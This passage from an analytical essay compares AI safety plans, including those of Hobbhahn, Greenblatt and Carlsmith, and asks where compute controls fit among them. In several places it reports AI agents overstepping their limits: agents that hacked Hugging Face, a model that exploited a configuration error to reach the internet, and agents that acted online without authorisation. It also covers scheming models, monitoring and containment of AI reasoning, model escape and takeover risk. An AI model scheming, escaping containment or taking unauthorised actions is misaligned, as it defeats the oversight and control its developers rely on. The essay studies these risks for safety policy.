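If *e* is 1 per cent, the answer is about 1 per cent when half of all attempts succeed and about 16 per cent when only one in twenty does. A long run of failures suggests that *p* is low, so a developer should trust the eventual success less. If the changes also teach the model to evade the checks, *e* rises.

This is a substantive reply to Mowshowitz because it describes a procedure that a company could follow and the conditions under which it would fail. Bowman acknowledges that the procedure gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety, one of the two things Shlegeris had wanted more of. He defends the choice by arguing that a deeper understanding could take many years, and that developers can't count on being able to wait when there is so little regulation, so much competition and such large benefits at stake.

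The procedure still takes time. Each round may require discarding much of an expensive training run, and the first warning signs may show that the best available methods need far more compute or data. In that case, Bowman writes, the plan works only if "the competitive and regulatory landscape" lets developers take as long as they need. He also says that developers should decide how far to investigate a warning sign partly by whether others are already taking much greater risks, so a company in a close race will investigate less. The bumpers therefore work best when something restrains the whole field, and Bowman does not say how to bring that about.

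## A plan for AI researchers by 2027 and three months of delay: Hobbhahn's post

Marius Hobbhahn's plan assumes that nothing restrains the field as a whole. He posted *What's the short timeline plan?* in January 2025 because he thought models had become so capable that acting without a clear plan was irresponsible, and he saw too few detailed plans in public. He calls the post low-effort and his suggestions nowhere near sufficient, and he hoped a funder would offer a prize for a better plan. But he lists his assumptions, so readers can work out which one led him to leave out compute controls.

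### Three months as a delay budget

Hobbhahn imagines that the leaders of an AI company ask him for a plan. They fully believe they will build AGI by 2027 and will carry out whatever he gives them, but they won't accept more than three months of delay. Those three months are the plan's delay budget, the longest pause or slowdown it assumes developers will accept for safety. Most plans have a delay budget, even if it is never stated. Bowman's is roughly the length of Anthropic's lead.

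The date comes from Hobbhahn's timeline, in which AI companies have large numbers of automated researchers by 2028. By 2029, after research has improved robotics, he expects AI to be able to do more than 95 per cent of the tasks that were economically valuable in 2024. By 2030 he pictures billions of superhuman systems working in politics, the military and the rest of society.

He argues that progress since GPT-2, a 2019 language model, was faster than most people expected. He also gives weight to the companies' own forecasts. He grants that companies have some incentive to exaggerate, but points out that several people who left them still expect AGI soon. Finally, he sees no fundamental obstacle left. He once thought there was about a 30 per cent chance that getting models to make good use of extra compute while they answer a question would be one, but OpenAI's o1 and o3 models changed his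 mind. These arguments don't establish 2027 in particular, but they make an early date plausible, which is enough to justify having a plan.

The value of a three-month delay depends on when the company uses it, which Hobbhahn doesn't specify. He hopes the first very capable system will compress 100 years of human safety research into less than a year. At that speed, three months would produce at least 25 years' worth of human work, compared with about three months' worth in early 2025. The 25-year figure assumes that the system is trustworthy and that the research mostly needs thinking. A commenter on the post expected AI to speed up projects limited by labour far more than those limited by compute.

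### Two minimum requirements

Hobbhahn expects a catastrophe by default unless a company achieves two things. One is to protect its model weights at SL4 or higher by the time an AI can replace a top researcher. Otherwise someone could steal the model, or the model could copy itself to machines outside the company. Most other safety work would then lose much of its value, because nobody could guarantee that whoever ran the model was applying it.

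The first AI that greatly speeds up research, say tenfold, must also not succeed at scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate. The company can use a system that doesn't scheme, or detect and block the schemes of one that does. This is crucial because the company will use the system to make the next one safe, and a schemer could sabotage that work.

Hobbhahn's default scenario has only a few AGI projects, perhaps one, and almost certainly all in the United States. The US government and military help guard them, and the best models stay private and work largely on safety research. He calls this a "minimal stable solution" and would prefer the world to be better prepared.

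One commenter thought SL4 was too low for this scenario, which relies on the United States keeping its lead. Under RAND's definitions, a company at SL4 should expect to lose its weights if a highly capable state makes stealing them a top priority. The commenter argued that if companies can't reach SL5 by themselves in time, a plan must either include another way to reach it, such as heavy government help, or still work after the weights are stolen.

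Controls on chips could reduce the harm from stolen model weights, because the weights are of limited use without the chips to run them. Hobbhahn doesn't make this connection, though he could have without assuming any new policy, because American export controls were already in force.

### The two layers

Layer 1, the one Hobbhahn calls absolutely required, has six parts:

1. Keep AI systems reasoning in text that people can read and that reflects the real reasons for what the systems do.
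2. Monitor that reasoning, and the systems' actions, much more closely.
3. Contain the systems so that one with bad aims could do little damage, even if nobody can read its reasoning.
4. Understand far better when, how and why models scheme.
5. Build stronger evaluations, partly to check that the monitoring and containment work.
6. Improve cyber and physical security.

If the reasoning stays readable, monitoring is the main defence and containment the backup. If it doesn't, they swap places.

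Layer 2 is still important, but Hobbhahn gives it lower priority:

1. Improve the alignment methods that companies already use.
2. Continue fundamental research, including work on interpretability and on supervising AI systems that do tasks people can't easily check.
3. Explain the company's safety plans to its own decision-makers, then to outside experts and the public.
4. Build a culture that puts safety first at every level of the company.

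Hobbhahn puts fundamental research in the second layer because he thinks that, with two or three years left, waiting to understand the fundamentals is too risky. He also thinks companies probably can't build the culture he wants in that time, since today it exists only in militaries, if anywhere. He would settle for leaders who agree in advance on what evidence would make them pause development, and who actively look for it. This is in some tension with his imagined company, whose leaders would end any pause after three months whatever the evidence showed.

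Neither layer of Hobbhahn's plan includes compute controls. He does suggest stopping employees from running large training jobs unnoticed, and says that a company with reliable automated researchers might dismiss its least trustworthy staff and give the others more compute. Both ideas concern the company's own chips.

He compares his plan to asking a carmaker to at least fit brakes, before anyone has thought about seatbelts or airbags. Compute controls might belong in the third, fourth or fifth layer, but he says he leaves those layers out because he is being pessimistic about alignment techniques, which suggests he had more technical work in mind.

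Hobbhahn lists good international governance among the conditions he merely hopes will hold. He also hopes that the companies' leaders will be trustworthy enough to use the first powerful system for safety research, that no war will derail the project, and that no outsider will sabotage the training runs. The plan treats international governance, like the absence of war, as something the company would benefit from but isn't expected to bring about.

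### What "absolutely required" means

Hobbhahn writes that any plan without the layer 1 measures would very likely end in catastrophe. One commenter broadly liked the plan but complained of an unwarranted "doom mentality". Taken literally, Hobbhahn's claim implies that a company is very likely heading for catastrophe even if it keeps its system's reasoning readable and monitors it well, but skips containment as a second line of defence. The commenter thought that readable reasoning and monitoring would very likely be enough to ensure that the first research-accelerating system wasn't scheming successfully. In the commenter's view, skipping containment would add some risk, as would falling short of SL4, but things might still turn out well by luck.

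Hobbhahn conceded the point. He said a more accurate claim would be that leaving out one of these measures clearly creates more risk than he, or humanity, should be willing to take, and that this threshold is far below certain catastrophe.

This affects which measures count as "required" and so belong in layer 1. If a measure is required when the remaining risk would be too high without it, a treaty that cut the risk by several percentage points might belong there as much as containment does. Compute controls would not qualify if "required" meant that everything fails without the measure, because a company could get through without them. Under the first reading, the treaty's place would depend on how much risk it removed and whether anyone could secure it. Hobbhahn doesn't estimate either, and he says that a better version of the plan would state the expected and acceptable levels of risk.

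### How the assumptions produce the list

The two layers follow fairly directly from what *What’s the short timeline plan?* takes for granted. With the premises spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. An AI that can replace a top researcher may exist by 2027.
2. The company will accept at most three months of delay.
3. Nobody is willing to stop racing.
4. Governance doesn't change much. Governments may make some voluntary commitments compulsory and require outside audits, but there is no major treaty and no large new law in the United States or Britain.
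5. Alignment research improves steadily, without a major breakthrough.
6. AGI is built in much the same way as today's models.

Therefore the plan can use only measures that a company can take alone, soon, and with better versions of the tools it already has.

Two of the post's premises make no difference to controls on chips. If alignment research did produce a breakthrough, interpretability might move up to layer 1. If AGI worked very differently from today's models, only the balance between monitoring and containment might change.

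If the developers were instead willing to stop racing but governments still did nothing new, the companies could agree to limit their training runs and let auditors check their compute records. This compute control would be weak because it would bind only those that signed.

Without the governance premise, every instrument on the list becomes possible. A government could license large training runs or negotiate a verified cap, and it could apply some of these rules to companies that wanted to keep racing. The premise is therefore the main reason the plan leaves out compute controls. Hobbhahn sets new ones aside because he is planning for a world that doesn't have them, and he never argues that they would do little good.

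It is sensible for Hobbhahn to plan for a bad case, but his layers are not evidence that compute controls are unimportant.

If the governance premise freezes policy as of January 2025, existing rules stay in force, including the American limits on chip sales to China. These limits may be part of why a scenario with all the AGI projects in the United States looked natural, although Hobbhahn doesn't say so.

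### The same argument with three years of delay

Hobbhahn suggests that someone should fix a safety budget and a level of risk, then ask which actions become feasible. A rough version of this exercise could change only the delay budget, so that the company would wait three years instead of three months. The system he expects in 2027 would then arrive in 2030, with every other premise unchanged.

Some technical priorities would change immediately. The company would have about five years instead of two, counting from the date of the post, to reach SL5. Fundamental research would be a more reasonable bet and could move into layer 1. The company could also more easily afford readable reasoning. Hobbhahn wants companies to pay up to twice as much for ordinary uses of AI, and up to five times as much where the stakes are high, if that keeps the reasoning readable. He admits that a company unwilling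 to wait more than three months might refuse.

The growth formula behind Shulman's estimate shows why it might. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, work that needs twice as much compute is delayed by about six months, and work that needs five times as much by about fourteen. This overstates the delay, because only running models takes the extra compute, not everything the company does. Even so, three months of delay looks too small an allowance for his first measure.

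The plan still omits compute controls because its governance premise excludes them, but it has a new problem. If a company with a three-month lead pauses for three years while its rival continues, it will resume almost three years behind, and the less careful rival will build the dangerous system first.

The company can therefore use the longer budget only if something slows the rival too. At fourfold growth, the same formula implies that a three-month pause is safe if the rival has at most about 71 per cent of the company's resources, and a three-year pause if it has at most one sixty-fourth. Few companies have a rival that far behind, and no company can set a rival back that far by itself. For pauses this long, a cap on everyone is more realistic than slowing one competitor.

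A three-year budget is therefore of little use unless the plan also drops its premise about racing or its premise about governance. Either the leading developers all become willing to wait and need a way to check on each other, or governments make them wait and need a way to enforce it. Compute controls serve both purposes, so they would move from outside the plan to near the top of it. There would also be three more years to build them. With a three-month budget, the company hardly needs compute controls for the pause itself, because its lead already covers the delay.

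A commenter who was also planning for timelines of two to three years had a similar strategy of avoiding vastly superhuman AI, using existing methods to align and contain weaker systems, and having those systems speed up technical work on governance. Governments and companies would then enforce the limit. Cheap AI labour might also make better verification methods feasible. The timeline is as short as Hobbhahn's, but the commenter doesn't assume that the race must continue, so the plan has a role for verification.

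A longer delay doesn't have to rely on limiting compute, however. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that developers must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). In a sequel that November, he proposed principles for a law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would rather block models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety than cap computing power. He would keep export controls on chips and limit China's remote access to data centres. These chip rules would restrain companies that regulators can't inspect and so can't hold to the capability rules.

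Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next ones, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Ninety days is about the same as Hobbhahn's three months, but Amodei's wait would apply to each such model. Four such models in a row would mean eight to twelve months of waiting if the periods didn't overlap.

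### The training pauses of 2026

When Hobbhahn wrote his post, three months was a guess about how long a delay a company might tolerate. In 2026, two leading companies interrupted their training for safety reasons, which gives some evidence of how accurate his guess was.

OpenAI paused training twice. Kahn (2026) reported in August that the company had stopped some training for two weeks after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, strengthened its defences and resumed on 1 October. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

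Anthropic also paused some of its training during the summer because agents in testing environments had taken unauthorised action on the internet, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

Unlike the first, Anthropic's second interruption did not follow an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, while Anthropic improved the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that Anthropic would extend the delay if progress on safety was unsatisfactory by January.

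The two interruptions at OpenAI add up to 25 days. Anthropic's planned delay is the longest at six weeks, which is half of Hobbhahn's three months unless Anthropic extends it. Hobbhahn's premise looks about right for what a company will do alone, and perhaps a little generous. Amodei's explanation fits the idea that a company's lead limits how long it can delay. He calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

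With a delay budget fixed in months, a company can also give up more progress as AI development speeds up. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that by late 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. If so, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a three-month delay would have a year before.

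The four interruptions are limited evidence of how long a company would wait as a precaution. Three were responses to incidents, and the known lengths of the two at OpenAI mostly reflect how long repairs took. Only Anthropic's delay in November bears directly on the question.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a pause slows a company down. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post by StanislavKrym, one person asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be using the same chips for the next stage of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that Amodei had committed himself so publicly that someone inside would expose a fake pause. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on an employee being willing to speak. An inspector with reliable records of what the chips had been running could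 settle the question.

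## Plans that make compute controls depend on political will: Clymer and Greenblatt

Hobbhahn writes his list for one situation, in which there is no major new law and little willingness to wait. Josh Clymer and Ryan Greenblatt rank measures differently depending on the situation.

Compute controls depend most on political will, the readiness of governments and company leaders to make sacrifices for safety. A verified cap on compute may be the best tool available to two governments that have agreed to slow down, but it doesn't help an engineer whose managers won't let her delay a launch by a week.

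*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends running several measures at once so that the plan still works if some of its assumptions fail. Someone who ranks measures conditionally instead picks those that suit whichever assumptions turn out to be true. That uses effort efficiently, but by the time the circumstances are clear, it may be too late for measures that take years to prepare.

### Clymer's developer, before and after AI speeds up research

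Clymer's early priorities, including losing no more than about 5 per cent of speed to safety work, apply until AI has roughly tripled the pace of AI software improvement. He assumes at most three years will pass before AI can readily automate AI research, so the 5 per cent limit amounts to a delay of less than two months, even less than Hobbhahn allows.

It makes sense for Clymer's developer, Magma, to wait to use its chips for safety if a month of safety research achieves far more once AI systems can do most of the work, and if a developer that slowed down early would have lost its lead by then.

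Clymer most favours a long coordinated pause, "if it can be achieved", but has only one line on how to verify it. His criteria for early priorities partly explain this. Compute verification should score well on usefulness to other developers, because every party to a pause would rely on it, and on the benefit of starting early, because some versions need new hardware installed first. It scores badly on safety added for the resources used if one company provides them, because that company can't install anything in its rivals' data centres. A government applying the same criteria could easily rank the priorities differently.

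Whether a pause "can be achieved" depends partly on whether anyone has built a way to verify it. If every developer waits to see whether a pause is achievable before working on verification, a pause becomes less achievable. Clymer could reasonably reply that Magma should leave this work to governments and outside researchers, but then the outcome he most prefers depends on people his playbook doesn't address.

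### Greenblatt's five levels of political will

Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five situations, from most political will to least. Under Plan A, a strong international agreement gives the world about ten years, enough for heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled approach to very capable AI. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading AI company uses up its lead of two to nine months, then makes a quick and possibly makeshift handoff. Under Plan D, a small team inside the company does what it can with limited compute. Under Plan E, almost nobody is trying, so the main task is to raise political will.

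Carl Shulman's formula, which links a rival's share of the leader's resources to how far the rival lags behind, roughly indicates which of these need compute controls. The last column below assumes that effective compute grows fourfold a year and shows the largest share a rival could have if the leader's resource advantage alone had to provide the time.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | Rival's largest share |
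|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several governments | About ten years | About a millionth |
| B | The US government | One to three years | A quarter to a sixty-fourth |
| C | The leading company | Two to nine months | 79 to 35 per cent |
| D | A small team in the company | Little or none | Not applicable |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Not applicable |

No country will ever limit a rival to a millionth of its resources, so Plan A can't depend on one country having a lead. Everyone has to slow down together, and each government has to be able to see that the others are slowing down. This requires verified limits on compute or an equivalent.

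Plan B needs a lead that ordinary competition is unlikely to produce. The US government could restrain American companies by law and widen the lead over China through export controls on chips. Some of Greenblatt's later work discusses harsher ways for a leading project or country to extend its lead, such as sabotage or weapons that could threaten data centres.

Plan C needs no new compute controls, because the leading company might be two to nine months ahead of the next through better staff and more money. Export rules would still lengthen its lead over Chinese rivals. In Plan D, the people who care about the risk have no say over anyone else's chips and hardly any over their own company's.

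### Plan C in more detail

In 2026 Greenblatt and a co-author drafted what they called a very rough roadmap for Plan C. As *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* presents it, a responsible company has a lead of one to twelve months. Its leaders will slow down for several months if they must, but they lean towards going ahead.

The roadmap's default is to keep building more capable models until one could, if aligned, take over both AI research and safety research. The company then pauses and uses most of its lead to make that system trustworthy. It pauses late because a more capable system does more safety research in each month of the pause. It keeps some of the lead in reserve because the AI systems that take over will also need time to work safely. The approach relies on the company being able to contain its models up to that point.

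The roadmap supports compute controls indirectly. It proposes that the company use AI labour to "buy time", partly by making slowdowns less burdensome for governments. AI systems could improve the on-chip features that enforce or record limits, and search for hidden projects. They could also inspect a rival's data centre from inside and report only whether the owner has complied, so that no trade secrets leak. Greenblatt and his co-author think humans or opposing AI teams could check much of this work, which matters when nobody fully trusts the AI doing it. Demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would also make governments more willing to act. If enough of this succeeded, the world could move from Plan C to B or A.

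The timing is tight, however. The roadmap makes buying time a priority throughout, but especially once AI has tripled the productivity of AI research labour, which is roughly the threshold Clymer uses. A company with a six-month lead might have an excellent design for a monitoring chip within weeks, but someone would still have to manufacture the chips and persuade other countries to install them. AI labour therefore helps most with methods that work on existing hardware.

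The lead hardly matters if American companies coordinate well but guard their models badly, and Chinese progress comes mostly from stolen American models and algorithms. Slowing down then has little downside, because the Chinese projects slow down too. Greenblatt and his co-author suggest that American companies could go at the speed China would reach by itself. If China couldn't replace the chips, export controls would lower that speed and so lengthen the time available. This argument about leaks is the opposite of the usual one, that they make a slowdown more dangerous.

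Plan C is still unsafe. The roadmap calls AI takeover "arguably the most likely outcome", which seems high given that Greenblatt had put the risk at 45 per cent under the less favourable Plan D. The two claims don't strictly conflict, because an outcome can be the most likely of several without reaching 45 per cent. But they suggest that his estimates are too rough for small differences between them to be meaningful.

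The company could also let its rivals overtake it, as Clymer's playbook allows, and put everything into safety research that others could use. Greenblatt and his co-author call this self-immolation. They doubt any chief executive would agree to it, but they think it quite plausible that, in hindsight, it will turn out to have been the obviously moral choice.

### Ten people inside the company

Buck Shlegeris had described the situation behind Plan D in January 2025, in *Ten people on the inside*, after many conversations with Greenblatt. The most careful developer he considers wants less than a 1 per cent chance that its AI escapes in the first year of deployment, and less than 5 per cent even if the AI tries hard to get round the safeguards. He thinks competition will probably prevent developers from meeting this standard. He therefore asks what happens at a company that talks about AI risk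 in general but doesn't take misalignment very seriously, apart from ten employees who do.

The company gives these ten people some freedom, but they have little political capital. It must be easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. Their measures therefore have to use little compute, and Shlegeris imagines the group having about 3 per cent of the company's total. The company will also drop any measure that makes a colleague's work harder. This favours techniques whose complexity only the team has to handle, such as monitoring the company's own AI agents.

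The constraint excludes nearly every compute control. Even a rule requiring approval for large training runs only within their own company wouldn't last, because it would make somebody's workflow harder.

Among other things, Shlegeris wants the ten to produce concrete evidence of danger, which could increase the will to deal with it. If they catch a model deceiving its developers and can show it convincingly, they may do more to bring about an eventual agreement on compute than they could by designing one. A commenter warned that an irresponsible company might forbid them to publish such evidence, or stop the research before they found any.

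The company's position also affects what the ten should do. If an irresponsible company is clearly ahead, responsible companies behind it should perhaps focus on safety research that the leader can adopt. If several companies are equally advanced and only some are careless, staff at a careless one should focus on preventing a disaster there, and people elsewhere can produce research that benefits everybody.

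Commenters thought Shlegeris was too optimistic. One, drawing on experience at Google, said that almost nothing useful leaves everyone's workflow untouched, though monitoring internal use after the fact might come close. The same commenter estimated that the team would get 0.3 per cent of the compute, rather than the 1 per cent that would match ten people's approximate share of the researchers, because the company would value their work less. Another said that 3 per cent of a large company's compute is an enormous sum to give people working on a subject it doesn't care about. The dispute about workflow is more serious, because the Google commenter thought the team could do useful work even with 0.3 per cent. If the ten can do only what inconveniences nobody, and that turns out to be very little, Plan D is hardly better than Plan E.

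One reader pointed out that a company might yield to a more careful competitor that was far ahead, but it can't easily tell who is ahead because companies keep their best results private. The reader wanted a way to prove a lead without revealing how to catch up, tied to enforceable promises to yield. Reliable records of each company's compute could supply part of the proof, but they would miss a lead that came from better algorithms.

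### The sum behind the priorities

Greenblatt attaches a risk of AI takeover to each plan. The total risk is each plan's probability multiplied by its risk, added up:

total risk = *p*A × *r*A + *p*B × *r*B + *p*C × *r*C + *p*D × *r*D + *p*E × *r*E

Here *p* is the chance that the world ends up in that plan's situation, and *r* is the chance of takeover if it does. In 2025 Greenblatt put *r* at about 7 per cent for A and 75 per cent for E. His figure for D was about 45 per cent, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of CeSIA, a think tank that works on AI risk. Greenblatt has since raised his estimate for A to about 19 per cent, in numbers for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario whose recommended path is also called Plan A.

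People can lower the total risk by making a better plan more likely or by making a given plan less dangerous. Moving one percentage point of probability from D to A lowers the total by 0.38 points, because the risk under A is 38 points lower (45 − 7). Cutting the risk under D by one point, say from 45 to 44 per cent, lowers the total by *p*D points, because the improvement only matters if D happens.

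| Change | Fall in total risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One point of probability moves from D to A | 0.38 |
| The same, with A's risk at 19 per cent | 0.26 |
| One point of probability moves from E to D | 0.30 |
| One point comes off D's risk, if D has a 50 per cent chance | 0.50 |
| One point comes off D's risk, if D has a 20 per cent chance | 0.20 |

On the 2025 figures, cutting D's risk by one percentage point reduces overall risk more than moving one percentage point of probability to A if D is more than 38 per cent likely. With the revised figure for A, that threshold falls to 26 per cent.

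The table also supports Shlegeris's remark that ten concerned employees are much better than none. Moving a company from Plan E to Plan D reduces risk by nearly four-fifths as many percentage points as moving the world from Plan D to Plan A, an international agreement. If the risk under A is really 19 per cent and the risk under E is still 75 per cent, moving from E to D reduces risk slightly more. Hiring a few careful people therefore looks like a very good option, since it is much easier than negotiating a treaty between the United States and China.

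### Why most effort goes to C and D

Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into making Plans C and D go better, and he stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. One reason is that work that helps only under Plan A can remove at most *p*A × 7 points of risk, which is all that A contributes to the sum, while the limit for D is *p*D × 45. Plan A would have to be more than six times as likely as D before work on it could remove as much risk. If the risk under Plan A were 19 per cent instead of 7, it would still have to be about 2.4 times as likely.

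Another reason is that people can act on C and D now. Ten employees can start monitoring their company's AI agents without a treaty, and a chief executive can use the company's lead for safety work without asking Congress. E has the highest risk, but by definition it has almost nobody to carry out any measure.

This reasoning leaves room for work on making Plan A more likely, depending on how much effort each percentage point takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Plan D has a 50 per cent chance and that a hundred people working for a year could cut its risk by two percentage points, which would lower total risk by one point. To match that, they would have to move about 2.6 points of probability from D to A, or 3.8 points on the revised figure. Nobody knows whether a hundred diplomats and campaigners could do that. Greenblatt's priorities would hold if the estimate were half a point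 but reverse if it were several points.

Pessimism about the ten people would also reverse them. If the commenter from Google is right that nearly every useful safeguard creates friction, the hundred researchers might cut D's risk by half a point instead of two, and moving about 0.66 points of probability to A would be just as good. People who doubt that technical work can succeed under bad conditions therefore have a reason to favour political work, even if they are no more hopeful about politics than Greenblatt is.

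The sum has a weakness that a better estimate of effort would not fix. Greenblatt's 7 and 45 per cent are risks given that the world is in each situation. A world that signs a strong agreement may differ in many other ways, such as having more competent governments or clearer evidence of danger. If competent governments account for part of A's low risk, pushing the present world into the same agreement would reduce risk by less than 38 percentage points. The reduction could also be larger than 38 points, since governments may sign only after AI has proved hard to control.

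In an essay, the head of CeSIA objects that Greenblatt's framework treats political will as a given, when people can change it. The writer estimates that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and thinks the ratio should be nearer one to one, or even three advocates for each researcher. The essay also argues that AI will probably accelerate technical safety research but not agreement between people, so human effort would gradually become more valuable in politics. CeSIA does this kind of advocacy, which the writer discloses.

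The objection is partly unfair, because a framework that assigns probabilities to the five plans lets anyone calculate the value of changing those probabilities, and Greenblatt makes raising political will the main task in Plan E. But the objection is also partly right, because a researcher who reads that Plan D is the most likely future may prepare only for D, and if enough researchers do the same, D becomes more likely. Political will also comes in degrees, so advocacy can help even if it doesn't reach the level Plan A requires.

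### What preparing compute controls is worth

In Greenblatt's terms, technical work on compute controls mainly affects the odds of reaching Plans A and B. Suppose an international agreement needs both willing governments and a way to verify compute. Then roughly

*p*A = *w* × *q*

where *w* is the chance that governments become willing and *q* is the chance that verification is ready if they do. If *w* is 10 per cent, raising *q* by ten points adds one point to the probability of A. That removes 0.38 points of total risk if the world would otherwise have been in D. But governments that were willing to sign and only lacked the tools would more likely fall back to B or C, where the risk should be lower than in D, so the true gain is smaller.

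With these invented numbers, preparing verification is only a decent investment. It would become an excellent one if *w* rose to 40 per cent while *q* stayed low, because each improvement in *q* would then count four times as much. The greater likelihood of government action would make compute controls a higher priority even before any government had acted.

People disagree about *q* as well as *w*. The CeSIA essay rejects the view that political will is low now but will rise by itself as AI becomes alarming, leaving verification as the main obstacle to an agreement. On that view, engineers should start on verification immediately. The essay argues that political will probably won't rise quickly enough without advocacy, and that basic verification methods are already good enough to start with. If *q* is already high, more engineering adds little and persuasion is needed more. The two camps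 could agree on all of Greenblatt's risk figures and still rank technical work on compute controls very differently.

### Capability restraint as a separate factor

Joe Carlsmith avoids some of this by treating restraint as a separate factor. His *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) distinguishes three "security factors": safety progress, which lets developers build a given level of capability more safely; risk evaluation, which lets them judge how dangerous the next step would be; and capability restraint, which means holding back from steps that aren't yet safe. A developer with excellent risk evaluation but no capability restraint would know how dangerous its next model was and still build it.

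In this scheme, compute controls are a form of capability restraint. They do a different job from interpretability and containment, so they don't have to be treated as alternatives to them. Better safety research reduces how much restraint is necessary but rarely removes the need for it, because research takes time even when AI systems do most of it.

Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes restraint by a single actor from restraint by several together. A developer acts alone when it "burns a lead", as in Greenblatt's Plan C, or drops out of the race. This requires no one else's agreement, but it has the same limits as any pause by one company. Collective restraint can come from domestic regulation or international agreement, and Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about domestic regulation. He finds it natural for a state to require detailed safety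 cases from companies whose mistakes could kill everyone, and to make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party has certified them. He works at Anthropic, which such a rule would bind, and writes in a personal capacity.

International restraint is harder, partly because there is no world government to enforce it. Carlsmith isn't sure there should be one, but he sees the chip supply chain as a source of leverage.

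He also challenges the assumption that rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence while its rival holds back faces a 50 per cent chance of extinction. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60 per cent, and if neither rushes, it is 10 per cent. A country that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush too. If it expects the rival to hold back, whether it has a reason to rush depends on how much it dislikes a world led by that rival.

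A little algebra shows how much. Count extinction as 0, a world led by one's own country as 1, and a world led by the rival as *v*. Suppose that if neither rushes, the outcome is halfway between the last two. Holding back is then the better choice when

0.9 × (1 + *v*) / 2 > 0.5

which is true whenever *v* is more than about 0.11. A country would have to think a rival-led world less than a ninth as good as its own before it preferred to rush. This is closer to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters do best by cooperating as long as each trusts the others to stay at their posts. Inspections and chip records can supply that trust.

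The result depends heavily on how dangerous each side thinks AI is. If a government believes the risks are a tenth as large (5 per cent when it rushes alone and 1 per cent when nobody does), the threshold for *v* rises from 0.11 to about 0.92. That government will rush unless it regards the rival's victory as nearly as good as its own. Carlsmith acknowledges that some actors won't believe in the danger, and that they may rush regardless and refuse even a mutual slowdown. Karnofsky had such developers in mind when he denied that the race is a coordination problem.

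Carlsmith supports serious work on restraint, especially on "building the brakes", which would give societies the option to stop if the evidence got worse. He also thinks some forms of restraint could do net harm. An international regime might concentrate power over AI in very few hands, or cede ground to authoritarian states. A clumsy one might cause a backlash without making anyone safer. He disagrees with advocates who want the AI safety community to almost give up on technical research and campaign for restraint.

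One of the hardest design problems he raises is that safety research uses AI. A regime that shuts down all development also stops much of the work that the pause was meant to allow, but if safety research is exempt, inspectors need a way to recognise it. They can't do this by counting chips, because an experiment on making a model honest can use the same chips for the same number of hours as one on making it smarter. They would have to know something about what the chips were computing. Exemptions would also tend to centralise AI development, since a few approved projects are easier to supervise than many, and that brings back the concentration of power that worries Carlsmith most.

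## Short timelines with compute controls first: Aguirre's essay and AI 2040: Plan A

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre avoids that problem by proposing a limit on how much computing any one AI system may use, whatever its purpose. An inspector could then count operations without knowing what they were for. Aguirre is a cosmologist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Like Hobbhahn, he thinks AGI may be only a few years away. But Hobbhahn asks how a company could build it without a catastrophe, while Aguirre wants governments to stop anyone from building it, mainly by controlling computing power.

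### Aguirre's caps

Aguirre reads "AGI" as autonomous general intelligence, a system that acts independently, works across most fields and is at least as capable as human experts. Many useful systems have only one or two of these properties. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can but does nothing else. Aguirre would let companies keep building such tools. He thinks combining all three properties is dangerous because the resulting system could replace people altogether, and nobody knows how to control a system more capable than its owners. He also doubts that the winner of a race to build one would benefit, since the system would absorb its owner's power instead of adding to it. He would prohibit such systems at least until someone can show that people can control them.

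The plan starts with compute accounting. Developers would use a standard method to calculate how many operations they used to train each model and how many per second they use to run it, and they would report the totals. This accounting would make it possible to enforce caps of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one.

On the assumptions used earlier for a run of 10^26 operations, the training cap would let a developer run about 320,000 H100 chips for 90 days. The speed cap equals about 100,000 H100s at full speed. A limit on training alone would not stop the owner of a permitted model from running it extremely fast, or as a huge number of cooperating copies, and it might do a year of human work overnight. The speed cap is still generous. By one common and very rough estimate, the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, so the cap would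 equal 100,000 brains.

Fixed caps also become less restrictive as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a run at the training cap would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^28 operations now. Governments would have to keep lowering the caps to compensate.

Aguirre would use liability to cover some of what the caps miss. Developers would be strictly liable for harm done by systems that combine all three properties, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness and could recover full damages from any company involved. A developer that showed its system lacked one of the properties would face only the ordinary, milder rules. Damages could therefore bankrupt the developer of a small, efficient model that stayed under the caps, unless the harm was so severe that courts could no longer award them. Aguirre also proposes safety standards that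 get stricter as systems become more capable.

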